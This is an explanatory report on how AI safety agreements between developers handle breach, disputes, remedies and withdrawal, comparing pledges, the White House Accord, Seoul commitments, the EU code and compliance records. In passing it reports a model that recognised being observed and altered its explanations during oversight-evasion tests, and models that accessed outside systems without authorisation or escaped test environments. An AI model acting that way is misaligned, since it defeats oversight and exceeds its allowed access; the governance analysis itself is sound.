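# Enforcement and dispute resolution in AI safety agreements between organisations

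## What these agreements are and what enforcement has to do

In a safety agreement, two or more AI organisations accept common safety standards. Most parties are developers, which train frontier models (the most capable models of their time). Others are evaluators independent of the developers, which test models or check safety practices, and bodies that write standards. Enforcement begins after one party suspects another of breaking the agreement. Someone investigates, someone rules on the case, and a party at fault fixes the problem, pays or leaves the agreement.

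By December 2026 the leading developers were publicly asking for limits on their own industry, but very few of these mechanisms existed. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios report, reported "no new laws, no real enforcement" in the eleven weeks since Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published his first call to slow down.

### Why a common standard needs an answer to breach

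Suppose every developer would prefer that all of them secure a dangerous model before training it further. Each still does better commercially if the others wait and it does not, because it reaches customers and investors first. A developer that waits alone loses ground and barely makes the world safer, since a rival trains the same kind of model anyway. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes this race to the bottom on safety as a collective action problem, which it defines, following Amanda Askell and colleagues, as a situation where all would be better off if all cooperated, yet each believes that defecting serves it better. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that the benefits of preparing for failures spread across everyone, while the costs fall on whoever slows development, narrows a release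 or keeps emergency capacity on standby, so organisations free-ride or hold out.

Insiders describe the pressure in similar terms. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, quotes a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a commercial race to the bottom "very real", but he also describes an opposing "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices attract recruits and customers, and rivals copy them. Ya Libnan reports that Anthropic recently delayed the pre-training of its next model (the first and largest stage of training) by six weeks, so a developer can hold back alone. However, the delay is weak evidence of what a developer does when waiting would mean losing the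 lead.

An agreement changes the calculation only if each party believes the others are keeping to it. A party that suspects a rival of breaking it, and has no way to find out, can either keep complying and risk being the only one, or quietly stop. A false suspicion does as much damage as a true one, so enforcement helps even when every party complies, by giving an accused party a way to clear its name.

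### Three developers and a disputed test

Developers A, B and C agree that if a model passes a cyber capability checkpoint, its developer will stop training it until an evaluator certifies its safeguards. A capability checkpoint is a measured ability that triggers agreed duties once a model shows it; here, the ability is attacking computer systems. Later, A says that B kept training its model after it had passed the checkpoint, and B replies that the test was faulty.

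The case is fictional, but the rule resembles real proposals. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, offers a starting point for shared safety standards, and in Ya Libnan's summary developers would prove their safeguards before crossing the next threshold. An older scheme comes closer still. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed "coordinated pausing", which Felstead sets out in five steps:

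1. Evaluations test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. A developer whose model fails stops training it, and stops developing and deploying similar models.
3. The other developers receive notice and pause their own similar models.
4. During the pause, the developers analyse the capability and put precautions in place.
5. Work resumes only when the models reach certain safety thresholds.

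The rule between A, B and C is narrower than coordinated pausing, since only the model that passed the checkpoint has to stop. Under coordinated pausing, a faulty test of B's model would also halt A and C, and A might then be the one disputing the test.

B has not denied that it continued training, and computing records could settle whether it did. A specialist would need to judge whether the test was sound. It is also unclear whether the three developers agreed that the duty to stop began with the test result or only with a correct test result. If it began with the result, B is in breach even if it is right about the test.

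### Four legal forms

The same rule could appear in four kinds of document, and what one party can do if the other breaks it depends heavily on which kind they chose.

A pledge is a public commitment that its makers do not intend a court to enforce as a contract. An example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) says it is one page long. If the rule between A, B and C were a pledge, A could do little more than complain in public or stop complying itself. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of AI governance arrangements, reviews the pledges that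 developers made at the White House in 2023 and at the Seoul summit in 2024, together with three developers' own safety policies. It finds that their only accountability mechanism is self-reporting without outside verification. The study predates the White House Accord, whose signatories also promise to work with an external auditor or evaluator.

The rules of a membership body bind the organisations that join it. The body can suspend or expel a member if its rules allow it, so the force of those rules depends on what membership is worth to the member. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, is the obvious example in AI. Felstead lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as its members in 2025 and describes a voluntary arrangement for sharing information among them, with very few public details about how it works.

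A contract is a set of promises between named parties that a court or tribunal can enforce. One version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, the "pausing agreement", is a contract in which developers would promise one another to commission a third party to test for dangerous capabilities, to give notice of a failed test, and to pause until the model met the safety thresholds. In another version, each developer signs only with a common auditor, who tells the others when to pause. The developers would then have no contract with each other, and whether one could claim against another would depend on the wording of their separate contracts with the auditor.

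Signing a code of practice backed by a statute is voluntary, but the code spells out how to meet duties that the law imposes anyway. For example, a developer that signs the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice can use it to show that it complies with the EU AI Act. Felstead notes that Article 55 of the Act requires model evaluation, risk mitigation and reporting from providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Under such a code, a public authority would pursue B, and A could at most report the matter to that authority.

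Some documents fall between these forms. In its Charter, OpenAI pledges to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. It leaves the specifics to "case-by-case agreements", so this is a pledge to make contracts later.

### The five tasks of enforcement

Enforcement starts with detecting a breach, which is difficult for AI training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) deals with agreements between states, but the technical problem is the same. It examines how outsiders could check that a developer follows its safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Most of the tools are immature, so a check that had to start soon would probably need deep access, such as letting inspectors read the code. B would be very unlikely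 to grant A that access, but it might grant it to embedded evaluators, who are outside testers working within a company with employee-like access. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with some. Even perfect detection would not guarantee safety, because a developer can fully comply with a bad safety case.

Then someone has to decide whether a breach occurred. This takes a person or body with authority to rule, and criteria the parties fixed in advance. The OpenAI Charter lacks such criteria. It does not define a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and gives only a typical example of when such a project is close to success. Felstead remarks that worries about criteria changing later are secondary when no criteria exist.

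Choosing a remedy means deciding what the injured party or the group gets: correction, money, an order, suspension or expulsion. For B, the options might be a new test, a pause as long as the extra training lasted, or a payment. Money fits badly because B keeps whatever lead the extra training gave it, and much of the danger falls on people who are not parties. A cruder remedy is to release everyone else from their commitments. Mengesha points to an Anthropic provision under which required safeguards can drop if another actor passes a capability threshold without them. This may deter a breach, but after a breach it leaves two careless developers instead of one, and Mengesha classes it as a relaxation of commitments.

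Getting B to comply with the remedy is a separate task, because B may lose the ruling and carry on as before. Courts can seize assets, and an association can exclude a member. Parties can also put something at stake before any dispute begins, such as a bond, so that nobody has to collect money from B afterwards. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud providers and government agencies would file plans of the form "if this happens, we will do that". They would back these plans with bonds or insurance, which they would forfeit if they failed to act when their own conditions were met.

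The last task is to govern exit by setting whether a party may withdraw, how much notice it must give, and which duties continue after it leaves. If B can leave on the day its model passes the checkpoint, the rule restrains B only for as long as B likes it, but B may refuse to sign an agreement it can never leave. One compromise is a notice period that outlasts any open investigation. A pledge is easier to escape because its maker can rewrite it, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* records that developers do revise their commitments unilaterally.

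### Who decides, and whether the result binds

Lawyers have several standard procedures for disputes. Two questions are enough to tell them apart.

| Procedure | Who decides? | Is the result binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | The parties themselves | Only if they settle and make the settlement a contract |
| Mediation | The parties, with help from a neutral person who cannot impose a result | Only if they settle and make the settlement a contract |
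| Expert determination | A specialist, on a defined technical question | Yes, because the parties have agreed to accept the answer |
| Arbitration | A private tribunal that the parties choose | Yes, and courts will enforce it |
| Binding mediation | The parties if they settle, otherwise the mediator | Yes, if the parties have validly agreed to it |
| Court action | A judge | Yes, subject to appeal |

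Expert determination suits B's complaint about the test, but it would not by itself settle whether B broke the agreement, which also depends on what B did and what the rule means. An arbitral tribunal could decide the whole dispute, or send the technical part to an expert and rule on the rest. Binding mediation, which is close to what practitioners call med-arb, saves time because the mediator who ends up deciding already knows the case. But B may be reluctant to show its training records to a mediator who could later rule against it.

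Every procedure in the table except court action requires the parties' consent, which is much easier to get before a dispute than during one. If A, B and C have made only a pledge, B can refuse all of these procedures except a lawsuit, and A may have no legal claim to sue on.

### What makes the case hard

Proof that B kept training is in B's computing logs, its code and the model itself. These are trade secrets, and if the model is good at cyber attacks, disclosing them is also a security risk. Someone other than A therefore has to examine them and report a conclusion, which A has to accept without seeing the evidence.

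Parties can honestly dispute the measurements. The White House Accord provides for neither a common auditor nor a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two competent evaluators could test the same model differently. Mengesha cites work showing that even sophisticated capability evaluations miss how risks develop in practice. Some models also react to being tested. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra began to recognise when it was being observed and to alter its explanations during tests of its ability to evade oversight. B's objection may therefore be sincere and correct, but a developer in plain breach could make the same objection every time.

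Harm may also happen faster than a dispute can be resolved. Amodei has suggested to Congress, among other measures, a pause of 60 to 90 days before a new model is allowed to help develop the next one. A tribunal that took a year to rule on such a pause would decide long after it had ended. Much then depends on what B must do while the dispute is open. A mistaken accusation delays B by months if B has to stop, but letting B continue means that a correct accusation comes too late to prevent the harm. Mengesha adds that nuclear safety and other fields built their routines over decades of practice, and that AI's shorter response times may leave no time to learn that way.

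These agreements have few parties, so expelling one matters more than it would in a large association, which can carry on much as before. If A and C expel B, only two developers remain bound by the rule, and B may train as it likes. A developer that never joined isn't bound either, which is why Amodei now argues that only a legal mandate can ensure universal compliance.

The people who know most about the matter are B's rivals, A and C, who both gain if B stops, whether or not it broke the rule. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Tom's Hardware that he thought many of the views behind developers' calls for safety laws were genuine, but that commercial interests were also involved. B could say the same of A's accusation. An independent evaluator has no model of its own to sell, but one that depends on developers for fees or access has reasons not to offend them. Letting A and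 C decide is also legally risky, because rivals who jointly tell a competitor to stop may be restricting output. Huamani reports that in September 2026 subscribers to AI services sued four developers over an alleged agreement to slow down.

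## What current AI safety agreements say about breach, disputes and withdrawal

A breach of an AI safety agreement raises four questions: who may complain, who decides whether there was a breach, what remedy follows, and whether the party could have avoided the consequences by withdrawing first. Most current agreements answer one or two of these at most. The European Union's code of practice answers nearly all of them, but only because a statute backs it. The clearest example of a named decision-maker comes from a commercial contract that has little to do with safety.

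### Seoul, 2024: each developer sets its own limits

In May 2024, sixteen companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk from a model would become intolerable, and the steps the company would take if a model reached one. If the company could not bring the risk back below the threshold, it would not develop or deploy the model.

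That is a capability checkpoint with a duty to stop, and it goes further than anything in the White House Accord. However, each company writes its own thresholds, tests its own model and judges whether its precautions are adequate. A would have no grounds for complaint if B had set its threshold very high. If B had set it low and trained past it, A would probably learn of this only from B.

The companies agreed to report publicly on how they carried out the commitments. They could withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. They also agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing risks, so a company could meet this duty by saying that none do. The text has no provision for a company that misses the deadline, breaks its own framework or wants to leave.

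### The Frontier Model Forum: entry conditions and an unpublished agreement

When Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, they announced conditions for joining it. A member has to develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to their safety and be willing to contribute to the Forum's work. A developer that abandoned its safety practices would arguably no longer meet the second condition. But the published conditions are for joining, and they don't specify who would decide whether a member still meets them.

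In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities in models, threats from people who try to misuse them, and capabilities that cause concern. The agreement is closer to a contract than the Seoul commitments are, but the Forum has not published the text, so outsiders cannot tell what it says about disputes, if anything.

A duty to share information is also unusually hard to police. An organisation can't complain that its partner kept quiet about a flaw unless it knows that the flaw exists and that the partner knew about it. Such a breach would normally be discovered only after something had gone wrong, when investigators read the partner's internal messages.

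There are decent reasons to keep a text like this private, since it might describe what kinds of weakness members look for. The parties can still enforce a confidential agreement between themselves, and arbitration is often confidential too. But secrecy removes pressure from outsiders, who can't accuse a party of breaking a promise they haven't read. Unpublished government texts raise the same problem. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the administration in September to release a separate framework for reviewing frontier models, on the ground that Congress needed to see it while writing its own rules.

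### The White House Accord: four layers within each company

The accord's full title is "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The official text is the copy President Trump posted on Truth Social on the day of the signing. According to Mascellino, the post is two pages long, including a page of signatures, which probably explains why descriptions of its length differ. Trump signed the accord alongside executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia.

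The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the wording. The opening principle is that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Four "layers of controls and audits" follow:

1. The company puts "robust internal controls" in place to track what its models can do and how well aligned they are, both while it trains them and once they are in use. (Alignment means, roughly, that a model behaves as its developer intends.) The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical dangers and similar areas, and they must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
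2. The company empowers an internal team to check that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. The company works with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses the same things from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

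All four layers concern a company's relations with its own staff, auditor and directors. None of them obliges a signatory to check on another, warn it or wait for it. The text also contains no capability checkpoint, so a rule like the one between A, B and C could not come from it. The companies' only joint activity will be meeting to establish standards and best practices, which could in time produce the common rules that the text lacks.

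The clause on hacking would cause trouble in a dispute because it can be read in two ways. Mascellino connects it to recent disclosures by three signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had reported test incidents in which models reached beyond the test environment. If this happened again, a critic could argue that the company had promised its models would not do this. The company could answer that it had promised only to have robust controls with that aim, and that robust controls sometimes fail. A lawyer drafting a contract would choose between a promise of a result and a promise of effort, and would name someone to settle the question if the wording was still unclear.

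The closing lines of the pledge allow that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but affirm that the companies "are committed to doing this" whether or not anyone requires it. Trump called the document "morally binding". An analysis on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, points out that the pledge creates no legal requirement, imposes no penalties, gives no federal agency the job of supervising compliance and sets up no government certification.

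### What happens after a bad audit

Suppose B has signed the White House Accord, and its external auditor finds that B's monitoring missed a dangerous capability for two months. The auditor's report goes to the board committee, which must ensure that B fixes the problem. The committee is therefore a decision-maker of a kind, and the remedy is correction. This may be the best arrangement available for ordinary faults, since B's engineers can repair a monitoring system before any tribunal could order them to.

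The difficulty comes when fixing the problem is expensive. According to Mondaq, a company may have enormous financial reasons to release a model quickly even though testing has found unresolved risks, and the board committee provides a way to bring those risks to the directors. But the text does not prescribe how the committee should work or what it must do about a serious finding. The committee could order a halt to training or accept a plan to repair the monitoring after release. B has no duty to publish the audit or show it to A, C or the government, so the other signatories may never hear of a bad choice by the committee.

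The text also sets no rules on auditors' qualifications, independence, methods or reporting. Mondaq treats this as the main weakness, because an auditor that the company hires and pays differs from one that an outside body appoints. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes the free choice of auditor as an advantage because it avoids the usual problems of government licensing.

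The Cato Institute has a point about routine checks, because AI evaluation is a young field and a licensing scheme might fix today's methods in place. Letting companies choose their own evaluators works badly in a dispute, because the only outsider with access to the evidence would be one the accused company picked and pays. The signatories could address this without government licensing by agreeing on a list of evaluators. Each company would choose its regular auditor from the list, and the other signatories could choose a second one when they have a serious complaint. The text neither provides for such a list nor rules one out.

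The President signed the document, but it gives the government no duties or powers. The Cato Institute thinks the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, might act under consumer deception law against a company that breaks its public promises. Cato says nobody has settled which agency would determine whether controls are "robust", whether a clean audit would protect a company from being sued, or whether sanctions would be financial or a ban in practice through export controls. It says the government has already used export controls against Anthropic's models. Cato fears that this vagueness leaves the executive free to punish a developer with little justification.

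This worry differs from the usual one, that nobody will enforce a voluntary agreement. Both are reasonable, and a named decision-maker with stated powers would help with both by giving complainants somewhere to take a complaint and giving an accused company a fixed procedure and a limit on the consequences it could face.

### Who is outside the White House Accord, and how a signatory could leave

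The published wording has no withdrawal clause, so it sets no notice period and no duties that continue after a signatory leaves. A signatory could announce that it was leaving or stop complying without saying so. Either would damage only its reputation and its relations with the administration, though damaged relations might matter a great deal to a company that sells to the government or needs export licences.

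According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Microsoft's Satya Nadella, AMD's Lisa Su, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and executives of Palantir attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord. Microsoft and Amazon belong to the Frontier Model Forum, while Nvidia and xAI were not on Felstead's list of its members in 2025. The accord's signatories and the Forum's members therefore overlap only partly, and one group might be unable to hear a complaint that the other could.

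The Cato Institute also considers what would happen if a new frontier developer appeared later and declined to sign. It suggests that courts might eventually treat the four layers as industry custom and hold newcomers to them. This would require litigation, which would probably take years. Smaller companies might then be bound by rules they had no part in writing.

### The dates announced on 3 December 2026

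The text as signed had no deadlines, so for two months a company that had done nothing could claim to be working on it. On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories and set some dates. (SpaceX attended, where the September list had xAI.) CNA (2026) quotes the White House statement:

| Date | What the companies are to do | Wording of the commitment |
|---|---|---|
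| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | "agreed" |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for implementing internal controls | "agreed" (CNA's word) |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for internal controls in place | "committed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance | "will aim to" |

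These dates make compliance with the White House Accord easier to check. On 1 January 2027, for example, a journalist could ask a company whether it has an external auditor. As of 4 December, none of the deadlines had arrived.

The board review is the only step at which anyone judges compliance, and it has the weakest wording. A company whose committee first met in March could truthfully say that it had aimed for January. Each committee will also review its own company, so each signatory will judge its own compliance. The passages that CNA quotes specify no consequence for a company that misses a date.

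The companies are to hire auditors by the end of December, but the minimum standards are not due until a month later, so an auditor may start work with no standards to audit against. The auditors might help to write the standards, which would use their expertise, but they would then be checking a company against rules they had drafted for it. The phrase "minimum internal standards" also leaves it unclear whether all six companies will share a minimum or each will write its own. If each writes its own, two companies could behave identically and only one be in breach.

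The December statement also changes the wording on hacking, from access in "unintended" ways, which the September text forbids, to access in "unexpected" ways. The two can differ, since a developer might well expect a model to break out of a test sometimes without intending it to. The change may just be loose drafting in a press statement, but with no agreed interpreter, a company in a dispute could pick whichever version suited it.

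The task force doesn't fill that gap. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report, says Trump announced it in October, under director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, to coordinate federal work so that America keeps its lead in AI. That gives it a reason to call meetings and ask for progress, but no mandate to hear complaints, and that aim might make it reluctant to hold back a leading developer.

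### Embedded evaluators and a planned authority

Amodei's first essay on pacing, in September 2026, proposed three steps: evaluators embedded within developers, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would match it.

An embedded evaluator would have helped A a great deal, since someone independent would have been in B's offices during the disputed training. But an evaluator who can see a breach can't necessarily rule on it or stop it. Those powers would have to come from the evaluator's terms of work, such as whom it may tell and whether the company may dismiss it after an unwelcome report. The promise to match also leaves the relationship between the two companies unclear. If Anthropic removed its evaluators, OpenAI might consider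 itself released, or it might regard its promise as one to the public that still stood.

At the second step, industry coordination, an agreement between developers would need rules on disputes. One candidate for this role is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, a planned body modelled on FINRA, which disciplines American stockbrokers. As of September 2026, its planned enforcement powers had not been set out, although the comparison with FINRA depends on them.

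### The EU code: a voluntary text with a statute behind it

The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Under its safety and security chapter, a developer defines levels of systemic risk, decides in advance which are acceptable, and goes ahead with a model only if the risk is acceptable. The developer still writes many of its own limits, as under the Seoul commitments, but it also reports its framework and assessments to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

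The EU AI Act imposes the same duties on developers whether or not they sign the code, so signing changes only how a developer proves that it has met them. A developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means, which is likely to involve more questions and more uncertainty. By the same logic, a signatory that departs from the code doesn't automatically infringe the Act, because it could still argue that it complied in another way.

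The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. If it suspected B, it could proceed roughly as follows:

1. It requests documents and information from B.
2. If these are not enough, it evaluates the model itself or appoints independent experts to do so, and it can demand access that extends to the source code.
3. It may open a "structured dialogue" with B. If B offers measures that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.
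4. Otherwise it can require B to comply with the Act, to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
5. It can fine B up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. B can challenge the fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union.

The EU AI Act contains most of what the other texts lack. If B says that the test was faulty, the Commission can order another one. The third step is a settlement procedure, which has the same drawback as binding mediation because the Commission also rules on the case if the talks fail. The Act also requires the Commission to consider commitments made under a code when it sets a fine, so signing a code may help a developer even after an infringement.

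A's own position is weak. The Act gives a formal right to complain to downstream providers, which are companies that build products on another company's model. A scientific panel of independent experts can also alert the Commission to a risk. A rival that uses none of B's models has no comparable right. It can write to the AI Office, but it can't make the office open a case, and any fine goes into public funds. This makes the procedure harder for competitors to abuse, but it leaves A dependent on how busy or interested the Commission is.

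A developer that withdraws from the code loses a convenient way of proving compliance but keeps all its duties under the Act. It would have to stop offering its models in the European Union to escape those duties.

### Microsoft and OpenAI: a contract that names the judge

The safety texts are vague about who decides, but the same companies can be precise when money is at stake. For years, Microsoft's rights under its partnership with OpenAI covered only technology from before artificial general intelligence (AGI), and OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived. OpenAI could therefore end valuable Microsoft rights by declaring that it had reached AGI.

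In October 2025 the two companies announced new terms. If OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. The consequences were fixed in advance:

- OpenAI would go on sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.
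- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would run until 2032 in any case.

This is a form of expert determination in which the contract sets out what follows from the experts' decision, so the companies don't have to argue about remedies afterwards. The 2030 date also limits the damage if the panel never decides. However, the announcement omitted who would appoint the experts, what test for AGI they would apply and how they would proceed, and the companies could dispute any of these. They have revised their deal several times since 2019, so the October 2025 terms are more useful as an example of drafting than as a guide to the companies' current obligations.

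A, B and C could copy the design and ask a panel whether B's model had passed the capability checkpoint, but they would have to change who starts the process. Under the Microsoft and OpenAI terms, OpenAI makes the declaration because it gains if the panel agrees. B gains nothing from announcing that it has passed a checkpoint and must stop training, so the panel would probably never meet if only B could call it. A, C or an embedded evaluator would need the right to refer the question, perhaps with a fee or a limit on repeated referrals to stop a rival from using the procedure to harass B.

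### The answers side by side

In this table, "absent" means the published text has no provision on the point, and "unpublished" means any provision that may exist is not public.

| Text | Who may complain? | Who decides? | What remedy follows? | How does a party leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Absent | Each company, about itself | Absent, apart from each company's promise to stop if it can't reduce a risk | Absent |
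| Frontier Model Forum, conditions of membership | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Frontier Model Forum, information-sharing agreement (March 2025) | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| White House Accord (September 2026), with the December dates | Absent; auditors report to the company's own board committee | Each company's board committee, about its own company | The company corrects the problem; penalties absent | Absent |
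| EU code of practice, with the AI Act | Downstream providers; the scientific panel can send alerts | The Commission, subject to the Court of Justice | Binding commitments, restriction or recall of the model, fines | A signatory can abandon the code, but the Act's duties continue |
| Microsoft and OpenAI terms (October 2025) | OpenAI starts the process by declaring AGI; other complaints unpublished | An independent expert panel, on AGI only | Revenue sharing and research rights end on verification | Unpublished, though some rights end in 2030 and 2032 |

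## How AI developers have kept, changed and left their commitments

Since 2023, outsiders have accused AI developers of breaking several of their safety promises. In most of these disputes, nobody had the power to rule on the accusation. Only one, California's lawsuit against OpenAI, has reached a court that could change a company's practices, and that case began only in November 2026. The record is therefore reasonable evidence of what companies do when they judge their own compliance, but we can infer little from it about how they would behave if a tribunal could order them to stop training a model.

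### Scores against the 2023 White House commitments

In 2023 fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, covering areas such as testing, security and public reporting, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. A company earned a point only if its own material, published by the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator describes, so leaks and press reports did not count.

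| Company | Share of the 30 indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The average compliance score was 53 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum scored highest, but membership may not be the reason. The commitments fit their businesses best, and all six signed in the first round.

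Scores varied even more between commitments. Watermarking and tracing the origin of AI-generated content scored 92 per cent, partly because companies that make no audio or images met those indicators automatically. Rewarding outsiders who report flaws scored 34 per cent. Security for model weights (the files that contain a trained model) scored lowest, at 23 per cent in the paper's detailed results but 17 per cent in its abstract. Eleven companies scored zero on it.

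A company could score zero because it broke its promise or because it published nothing about keeping it. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, the companies had promised public reports under only one of the eight commitments. A company also has good reason not to describe its defences to potential thieves, so the security scores are probably too low as a measure of what companies did. Other scores may be too high, because the researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that worked against it. The study also can't separate the effect of the promise from what the companies would have done anyway. For example, all sixteen reported what their models can do, but they also do this to advertise them.

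Checks on whether developers keep their commitments are still rare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes this to three factors. Most safety frameworks are new, companies publish little, and there are no standard external audits. Much of the later research has instead examined how the commitments are worded. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

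Low marks are unsurprising when a young field is measured against industries with decades of practice. Vague wording is a bigger problem for anyone with a complaint. Many frameworks use phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" for serious steps such as pausing development, and a company can hardly break a commitment worded that way.

### Google and the missing safety report

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. It had promised in 2023 to publish reports with its safety evaluations, and it made similar commitments in Seoul. Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, argued that the commitments clearly covered the model because Google had called it state of the art.

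Google first answered that the model was an "experimental" release, which it had already tested and would document later. However, TIME points out that Google had by then offered the model to all its hundreds of millions of free users. Google published a short model card (a document describing a model and its tests) 22 days after release. On 28 April it added 17 pages of detail, which mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

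PauseAI, a campaign group, took up the complaint and in August published an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025), the signatories asked Google to publish future evaluations on a fixed timetable, to name the agencies and firms that test its models, and to count a model as deployed once the public can use it. They addressed these demands to Google itself because the commitments had set up no other body to receive them.

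Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments. It also told TIME that it had shared the model with three named testing organisations and with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute received the model only after its public release.

PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* accuses Google of breaking two commitments. It says Google broke the "spirit" of a commitment to assess models before deployment, because the first report came late and mentioned no external tests. But that commitment asked companies to consider external evaluations only "as appropriate", so Google could have complied by testing the model itself. PauseAI also says Google "explicitly" broke its promise to explain whether governments take part in assessing its models. This charge is harder to rebut, because in April Google did not answer reporters' direct questions about the British institute.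 Google's statement in August, five months after the release, arguably repaired the breach.

The campaign therefore got some information from Google but no admission or ruling. It also did not settle whether a model that anyone can use counts as deployed if its maker calls it experimental, the question that would matter most next time. OpenAI made a similar argument that year when it published no technical safety report for GPT-4.1, saying the model was "not a frontier model". Both companies left their commitments in place and argued that the models fell outside them.

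### Late and missing frameworks under the Seoul commitments

The duty to publish a safety framework was much easier to check. Sixteen companies first accepted the Seoul commitments and four more joined later, and all twenty were due to publish by February 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported in November that eight had not published, including all three Chinese signatories, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI. This complaint came from researchers who had counted the published frameworks, and there was no one they could submit it to.

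Public attention may have some effect on a company that has already started writing a safety framework. xAI released a draft in February 2025 and promised a finished version within three months. When it missed that deadline, the Midas Project, a non-profit that tracks AI companies' policies, pointed this out publicly. xAI published its framework in August, but it may have been about to do so anyway, so this is only weak evidence that the criticism worked.

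### OpenAI and the meaning of its own framework

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated "high" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had skipped safeguards that its own framework required to stop such a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. Nolan (2026) explains in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that SB 53, a California law requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, had been in force since January. The accusation against OpenAI, unlike the one against Google, therefore alleged a breach of the law.

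OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards applied only when high cyber risk coincided with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report released with the model. It also said the model had not shown such autonomy, but acknowledged it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on indirect tests and the judgment of its own experts.

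The Midas Project answered that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already led global benchmarks for autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. Tyler Johnston, The Midas Project's founder, thought a violation would be especially embarrassing because the law lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed.

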